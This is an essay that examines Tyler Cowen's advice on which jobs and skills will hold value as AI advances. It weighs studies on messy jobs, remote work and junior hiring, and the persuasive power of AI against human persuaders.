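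Cowen has given a good reason to distrust lists like his own. In March he warned academics on Marginal Revolution (2026) that a skill may look exclusively human only because the big AI companies have not yet made it a priority. "Eventually it will rise to the top of the list," he wrote. His career advice could speed this up, because some of the data jobs he recommends would help robots take over the physical jobs he also recommends. For example, he mentions video of people folding clothes as a source of data, and a robot trained on enough of it could fold them.

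### Messy jobs

The column's first piece of advice is to look for a messy job. Cowen takes the term from *Messy Jobs* (2026), by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, three economists who study how firms organize work. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, Garicano defines a messy job as one whose output comes from many different tasks, many of which affect each other. Filling in tax returns from payslips and receipts is the opposite because it is a single task with known rules.

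Cowen's example of a messy job is the head of engineering at a factory, who decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them, and negotiates these decisions with workers and superiors. AI could excel at most of these tasks and still be unable to walk the factory floor and persuade a manager to redesign a process. Cowen adds that AI will make people in such jobs more productive, so in his terms they are complements to AI.

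Bookkeeping clerks and accountants are a good test of the idea because they work with much the same figures. A clerk records transactions and reconciles ledgers, and a firm can hand that work to software without losing anything else the clerk does. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal exposure, so a client can't easily buy the calculations from a machine and the judgment from somebody else. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano cites official US projections that employment will fall by 6 percent for clerks and grow by 5 percent for accountants and auditors in the decade to 2034. In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94 percent, but the United States still has 1.6 million of them. The numbers fit the theory, although the projections could prove wrong.

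What happened to travel agents is less comforting. Online booking took over searching and ticketing, and employment is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. The agents who stayed moved on to planning expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano takes this as evidence that automation left agents with the better part of the job. He may be right, but the average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left. Either way, the messy part of the work supports far fewer people than the whole job once did.

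The theory also relies on the cost of switching between person and machine. Garicano describes a customer service firm in Hangzhou that has used its own AI model for two years and still needs human agents, because routine calls turn delicate without warning and passing callers back and forth would cost too much. This is a good argument for keeping the agents while the machine can handle only the routine part of a call, but once it can handle the whole call, the firm has a reason to remove the person to avoid the switching cost.

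AI agents have quickly become better at completing whole projects. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests them on real, paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

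That progress threatens the parts of Cowen's list that a worker can deliver over the internet, such as organizing data, drafting legal text, preparing regulatory filings and analyzing experimental results. Line repair and elder care are much safer. Messy jobs are somewhere in between. A freelance project usually comes with a brief, so somebody has already worked out what the client wants, which is often the messy part. But if one person can write the briefs and hand everything else to agents, a company needs fewer people in messy jobs.

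Messy jobs are also hard to get at the start of a career. People rarely become head of engineering at 22, and they usually prepare for such jobs by doing the well-defined tasks that AI does best.

### The warning about working from home

Cowen tells young workers to be wary of working from home and to get noticed at the office. He cites a recent study without naming it, but his description fits *The Broken Ladder* (2026), by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler. They asked whether AI or remote work better explains why juniors have made up a smaller share of new hires since 2022. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

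Each occupation received two scores, one for how much of its work generative AI could speed up and one for how often employers offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022. The two scores are hard to separate because they rank occupations so similarly. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians are near the bottom.

Remote-work exposure and AI exposure, taken separately, predict the decline in junior hiring about equally well. Lambert and Schindler compared occupational groups within firms and found that one standard deviation more remote-work exposure was associated with a drop of 1.9 percentage points in the junior share of new hires, compared with 1.6 points for AI exposure. When they entered both scores together, the remote-work effect shrank only to 1.6 points, while the AI effect fell below half a point. By 2025, the junior share of newly hired financial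 analysts had fallen by about 5 percentage points relative to that of carpenters, who rarely work from home. Lambert and Schindler's explanation is that juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when they work remotely.

Evidence from a single company supports this explanation. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel (2026) reports that people at a Fortune 500 firm got more feedback when they sat next to their colleagues, and that younger workers lost the most when they didn't. The firm hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. It went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, except for teams spread across several places. Emanuel's rough estimate is that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since before the pandemic.

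Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler's measures of remote work are "very indirect" and that they have shown only a correlation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that their 19 percent gap for young workers persists when they control for remote work. Both studies could be right, because one counts young employees and the other measures the junior share of new hires. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* offers a way to combine them. Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, but the pandemic may also have split office work into separate digital tasks that AI could then take over more easily.

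Cowen's advice goes further than the study he seems to rely on. Lambert and Schindler compared occupations, regions and firms. They did not compare people who work in the office with colleagues who work from home. A 23-year-old who commutes every day to a half-empty office will get little of the feedback that Emanuel describes, so looking for a team that sits together would make more sense.

### How long rules requiring a person might last

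Some of the jobs on Cowen's list would exist only because of rules. He told Sana that many lawyers will write laws for AI systems. He thinks the systems would write better laws themselves, but he said, "I also don't think we'll let them do that." He predicts the same for parts of medicine.

Garicano argues that such rules can be hard to remove. Notaries keep their work in continental Europe because the law requires them and their lobby defends that requirement, and many European countries still effectively ban Uber. An AI agent also can't bear the consequences of a decision. Nobody can sue it, and a company can't dismiss it to show that things will change. Garicano grants that AI could in principle become accountable in this way, but notes that the registries, licensing systems and courts that hold human managers accountable took centuries to build.

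However, AI may not need its own legal standing if a company will accept the liability. Waymo can take responsibility for its driverless cars, and some American states have rules that allow this. An insurer might similarly accept an AI's reading of a scan if its error rate were low enough.

At DeepMind, Cowen predicted that political movements would try to slow or stop AI and that protectionism would have some effect. But he didn't see how it could keep a more productive technology out for good, partly because AI can work from another country. This is compatible with his confidence about lawmakers, because how well protectionism works depends on what the customer is buying. A company can get a market report from abroad whatever its own government thinks of AI. But a notarized deed has value only because a particular state recognizes it, so that state can insist on a notary for as long as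 it likes.

A rule that requires human involvement may protect few jobs, even if it lasts. Suppose clients need 10,000 contracts a year and a lawyer can draft 200, so the work employs 50 lawyers. If AI does the drafting and the law requires only that a lawyer review and sign, one lawyer might handle 2,000 a year, and five would be enough. A lawyer would still sign every contract, but the other 45 would need other work.

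### Working harder while it pays

In *Why you should work much harder RIGHT NOW*, a March 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen argues that if strong AI will lower the value of your human capital (the skills that earn you a wage), your wage today is high compared with what you will earn later, so you should work more now. If AI might raise the value of your skills, he says you should start learning to use it right away. He adds that you might also use the money to buy capital and land.

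Ignoring interest, someone who earns 100 dollars an hour today and expects to earn 50 in five years can work one extra hour now and take two hours off later for the same total income. The post repeats an example from a commenter called Ricardo. After hearing about the automobile, the best carriage maker in Belgium could take as many orders as possible or learn to repair cars, and either choice means working harder.

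Cowen limits the argument to jobs where pay can rise with effort, which excludes many people. The carriage maker is paid for each carriage, but a teacher on a fixed salary earns nothing extra for a longer week unless the effort leads to a promotion. Even then, the reward comes in later years, when, by assumption, the skill is worth less. The two halves of the advice, to work more now and to learn about AI, also compete for time. An accountant who takes on extra clients has less time to learn what AI agents can do, so it matters a good deal which half applies.

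As in freestyle chess, skill at working with machines can lose its value. Knowing a company's procedures well enough to redesign them around AI may stay useful for years, while a trick for prompting the current model may stop working with the next release. The blogger lennxa, in *Why you should work much harder RIGHT NOW*, objects that the whole argument assumes a slow takeoff, and that readers should follow it only to the extent they expect one. Extra hours can add up to real savings over five more years of good wages, but they can't add much over six months.

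## Income from fame, charisma and persuasion, and who loses status

Cowen expects the best-paid human work to shift toward people whom others want to meet, hear or follow. He has never set out the argument formally, but it rests on three premises. The first is that AI lowers the price of knowledge and good prose. The second is that buyers still care that some things come from a particular person. The third is that people have only so many hours to watch and listen, so anyone who can hold their attention has something scarce to sell. If these premises hold, presence, reputation and the ability to motivate should pay more, and knowing things and writing well should pay less.

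The argument mixes fame, charisma, persuasion and status. Fame means many strangers know who someone is. Charisma is the effect a person has on those who meet or watch them. Cowen doesn't equate it with good looks, and his example is Napoleon. Persuasion is getting someone to believe or do something. Cowen treats all three as ways to earn a living. Status is rank, so when some people move up, others move down. According to Lichtenberg, Cowen thinks losing status hurts more than losing income, and that people who fall in status suffer more than those who rise benefit.

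### From the 2023 lecture to the 2026 talk

Cowen made an early version of the argument in a 2023 lecture in London on language models. According to an attendee's notes, routine office work and memorized facts would lose value, while charisma, looks and personal networks would gain value, as would carpenters, gardeners and people good at managing an assistant. That September, Cowen (2023) applied the idea to his own profession in a newspaper column. He wrote that a professor who recites information would no longer impress anyone, and that teaching would shift toward "inspiration, charisma, mentoring", which he said only humans could provide "so far".

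In his January 2024 Bloomberg column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *What are the actual dangers of advanced AI?* (2024), Cowen predicted lower status and earnings for the "wordcel" class, internet slang for people whose talent is for words. Within five years, he wrote, good writing would be a less valuable skill because AI can improve almost any text. Speaking several languages would be worth less too. He pointed out that the West had given higher status to "ideas people" for centuries and thought AI might reverse this. *Practicing my handwriting in 1439* has a longer excerpt, in which he imagines a skilled carpenter having better prospects than an articulate lawyer in under 20 years.

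*Practicing my handwriting in 1439* objects that AI has so far made knowledge workers more productive, as search engines and the printing press did. But it also warns that higher productivity can leave fewer jobs. Machines made farmers far more productive, and although today's farmers earn decent incomes, there are very few of them.

A month after the column, Cowen predicted in Every's *Economist Tyler Cowen Thinks ChatGPT Will Change Your Job* (2024) that AI will narrow gaps at first, but that talented people "brimming with ideas" will gain the most in the long run. This seems to contradict the column, but both can be true if the money goes to people who carry out ideas rather than those who express them well. He told Every that the economy would reward "hyped-up executive function", roughly the ability to choose a project and get people and machines to finish it.

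In 2025 Cowen put more weight on connections. Appel (2025), in *How to use AI for writing*, reports his argument that AI models don't generally know secrets, so people will exchange them in person, and a network of human contacts could become 50 times more valuable, though that number is surely rhetorical. In the DeepMind talk of July 2026, he predicted that philosophers and musicians would put as much of themselves into their work as possible. An AI may write a good love song, but Taylor Swift sings hers as a woman who has just got married.

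### Cowen's own change of career

Cowen has followed his own advice. He told Sana that over two or three years he had moved two-thirds of his effort from writing to podcasts, public talks and mentoring. He said at DeepMind that he had made about 2.5 times as many in-person appearances since GPT-4 came out in 2023.

The reason Cowen gave Sana is that AI can write an 800-word column about as well as he can, or soon will, and for free. Readers often can't tell who wrote a text, and he expects them to stop caring. But he thinks people don't want to listen to an AI podcast. That preference may not last if listeners care only about how a voice sounds, because synthetic voices keep improving. If they want to know what Cowen thinks, his advantage is safer, but the same interest should protect his columns too.

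Cowen's success doesn't tell other people much about their own prospects. He has tenure and has blogged almost every day since 2003, so he was moving an existing reputation from one medium to another. A 25-year-old without readers can't give more talks unless somebody invites them. Cowen more or less concedes this. He told DeepMind that individual intellectuals will matter more, but becoming one will be harder and there will be "many fewer" people like him.

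### Lawyers, consultants and new intellectuals

Cowen expects income and status to fall for people who went to good schools, followed the rules and became partners in law, consulting or finance. In the Sana interview, he described their pay dropping from 2 million dollars a year in Manhattan to 350,000 at an energy company in Houston. At DeepMind, he gave the drop as 1.5 million to 300,000. These figures are guesses, offered half as a joke. Even at the lower pay, they would earn around five times the typical full-time American wage, so much of their loss would be in status.

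Cowen also guesses that two-thirds of them will be "toast" within 20 to 25 years. If careers last 35 years and a profession has equal numbers at every age, 57 to 71 percent of its members will retire in that time anyway, so firms could shrink by two-thirds without mass dismissals, almost entirely by hiring fewer young people. Cowen describes something similar in law, where partners would concentrate on winning and keeping clients and need fewer associates.

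He expects the same for intellectuals. AI already knows more than they do, and universities face falling enrollment and lower status. He compares the result to the nineteenth century, when there were few philosophers but people took figures like Hegel and Kierkegaard very seriously. Companies, churches, wealthy patrons and spouses would support the intellectuals who remain.

Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which has a staff of about 35, from 2013 to early 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) writes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did under him. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of his own work as a junior staffer there in the 1990s. The other 5 percent included finding a new tie for his boss, Joseph Stiglitz, who had spilled something on the old one. AI could not brief the president, testify to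 Congress or win over other officials, so Furman thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, are safer than many senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers.

Furman's account supports Cowen's view of which tasks stay with people. But it implies that about 25 of 35 posts, or 70 percent, would be unnecessary, and the council would not need 25 more people to do the persuading. Furman's estimate is for today's AI, while Cowen allows two decades or more for a similar loss. Furman distinguishes whether AI could replace the staff from whether it should, because junior economists learn by doing this work.

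### Who Cowen expects to rise

Cowen puts "AI maniacs" at the top, his term of praise for people absorbed in working with AI. His example is a 15-year-old from Long Island who has a company built on AI agents and whose grades are so bad that he hasn't thought about college. Cowen rates the boy's chances of doing very well as "reasonably high relative to his peers". But Cowen met him because the boy was asking for help with a grant, and teenagers whose AI companies have failed have less reason to contact him.

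Cowen told Sana that there will be many more billionaires and that people who are poor now will be much better off. The gains he describes for the poor are mostly things they can get cheaply or for free, such as expert advice, rather than higher earnings. According to Lichtenberg, Cowen also expects immigrants and workers in developing countries to gain, because they never had access to the old credentials.

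Parts of this forecast favor different people. Anyone with an internet connection can learn to run AI agents, so initiative might well help someone in Lagos catch up with someone in London. But if contacts and meeting in person become more valuable, the advantage goes to people who already live in the right city, hold the right passport and know the right people. That would include many of the lawyers and consultants Cowen expects to lose status, because they have excellent networks.

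### A human, or a particular human?

The behavioral economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, makes the best-developed case for the second premise, that buyers will keep paying for people. He expects jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, which he told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 covers goods and services whose value comes partly from human involvement. He argues that people spend more of their income on these as they get richer. Cowen told Lichtenberg that Imas is "right about many things".

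Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, varying how much AI had supposedly contributed and how many copies existed. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent and of AI-generated work by 21 percent. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) reports that even slight AI involvement in that experiment lowered bids disproportionately. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments that used ratings instead of bids and finds that people like the same painting less when it is labeled as machine-made.

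But buyers showed no such preference in the market for computer games that Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up for *Creative destruction*. Their three studies had 1,025 participants. Some designed simple games with an AI coding agent, over three rounds of changes. An AI also designed games alone, from a single prompt and with no chance to test them. In the first study, buyers paid an average of 47 cents to play an AI's game for a minute or more and 37 cents to play a person's. Buyers also paid less for games by professional designers and content creators, who had expected theirs to sell for 17 cents more than the AI's. Across the studies, buyers who didn't know who had designed a game paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's, and those who did know paid 6.0 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

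The results may differ because buyers can keep a print and show it to other people, while the game lasts only a minute. Neither experiment directly tested Cowen's premise that buyers care about a *particular* person, and the game designers were strangers to the people who bought from them. Conlon and Schwardmann say it is unclear how far their results extend to superstar markets such as music and books, and that familiarity between maker and buyer might matter. Their experiment is therefore bad news mainly for ordinary creative workers, who would have to sell their work as human-made without a famous name attached.

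Imas points out that the relational sector is much broader than art, since education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He also cites Starbucks, which hired more baristas after concluding that it had automated too much. But a patient may want a human nurse mainly because no machine can do the job yet, so 50 million is an upper limit on the number of these workers whose work buyers value for its human element. A higher price for human care also might not raise the pay of the people who provide it. *Human-Provenance Verification* notes that women, migrants and low-income workers do a disproportionate share of care work, and raises the question of who would capture the premium.

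In a reply below the essay, someone who appears to be Philip Trammell points out that the rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. Yet performers' share of spending is still about zero, he argues, because people kept inventing other things to buy. This is a strong objection to relying on performers, but a weaker one to Imas's broader claim, because teaching and care still take up a good deal of spending.

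### How many jobs have an audience

Chess is the best example in support of Cowen's view. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, but people still watch humans play. In Chicago Booth's *Your Grandkids Will Live in a Charismocracy*, John Paul Rollert contrasts chess with corn on the cob, since nobody cares whether a person or a harvester picked the corn. People watch a contest to see what another person can do. A tax return or a supply contract is more like the corn, because the client mainly wants it to be right. Rollert adds that even Magnus Carlsen, the best-known player alive, has less than a tenth of the wealth or name recognition of the quarterback Tom Brady.

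The number of jobs depends heavily on the size of the audience. In a city where 10,000 adults each spend ten hours a week with performers, teachers or coaches, demand totals 100,000 hours a week. If each worker spends 30 hours a week with customers, one-to-one sessions would employ about 3,300 people, classes of 20 about 170, and shows for 1,000 people about three. Online, one star could serve the whole city. Fame pays so well because one person can reach so many, which is also why it can't employ many people. One-to-one work employs far more, but each worker's pay has to come from a few customers.

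Income from fame can be very unequal. In *Rockonomics* (2019), the economist Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1 percent of performers took 60 percent of concert revenue in 2017, up from 26 percent in 1982. Many young Americans want a career built on fame. In a 2023 poll cited by Rollert, 57 percent said they would become influencers if they could.

Charisma can also affect who gets a job without creating any jobs. If ten candidates for one post all take speaking lessons, a different person may get it, but nine will still be turned down. Rollert expects the contest for charisma to take up much of people's time a century from now. He describes it mainly as a way to win admiration in a world with few material worries, so his forecast is more about status than income.

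### AI against human persuaders

Written persuasion no longer requires a human, although Cowen told Sana that "you need humans to persuade". *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared messages by people and by language models. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results varied a great deal, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

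AI's persuasiveness seems to depend partly on the information it has about its opponent. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive side in 64 percent of the debates that weren't tied. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over people.

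Those opponents were ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used much stronger ones, including 56 elite debaters, about 20 professional canvassers, and 87 laypeople who came through a three-week, four-round elimination tournament. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, which included feedback on how persuasive they had been. The AI, which was essentially instructed to supply relevant information, still beat the experts.

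These experiments removed most of what Cowen means by charisma, because participants couldn't see or hear the persuader and didn't know them by reputation. But a lot of paid persuasion is written, such as advertising copy, fundraising letters and sales emails. Cowen ranked marketing above engineering in 2013, and written marketing now looks exposed to AI.

The best evidence for Cowen's view comes from debt collection, where callers have to persuade people to pay. In *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), James Choi and colleagues compared AI and human callers contacting borrowers who had missed a payment. The AI recovered substantially less. Handing its cases to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but borrowers who first heard from the AI had still repaid less a year later. The researchers suspect that a promise to a machine feels less binding. Today's voice systems are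 much better than the one in the study, which may narrow the gap. But if people keep a promise because they made it to another person, a more convincing voice will help only if borrowers don't know it's a machine.
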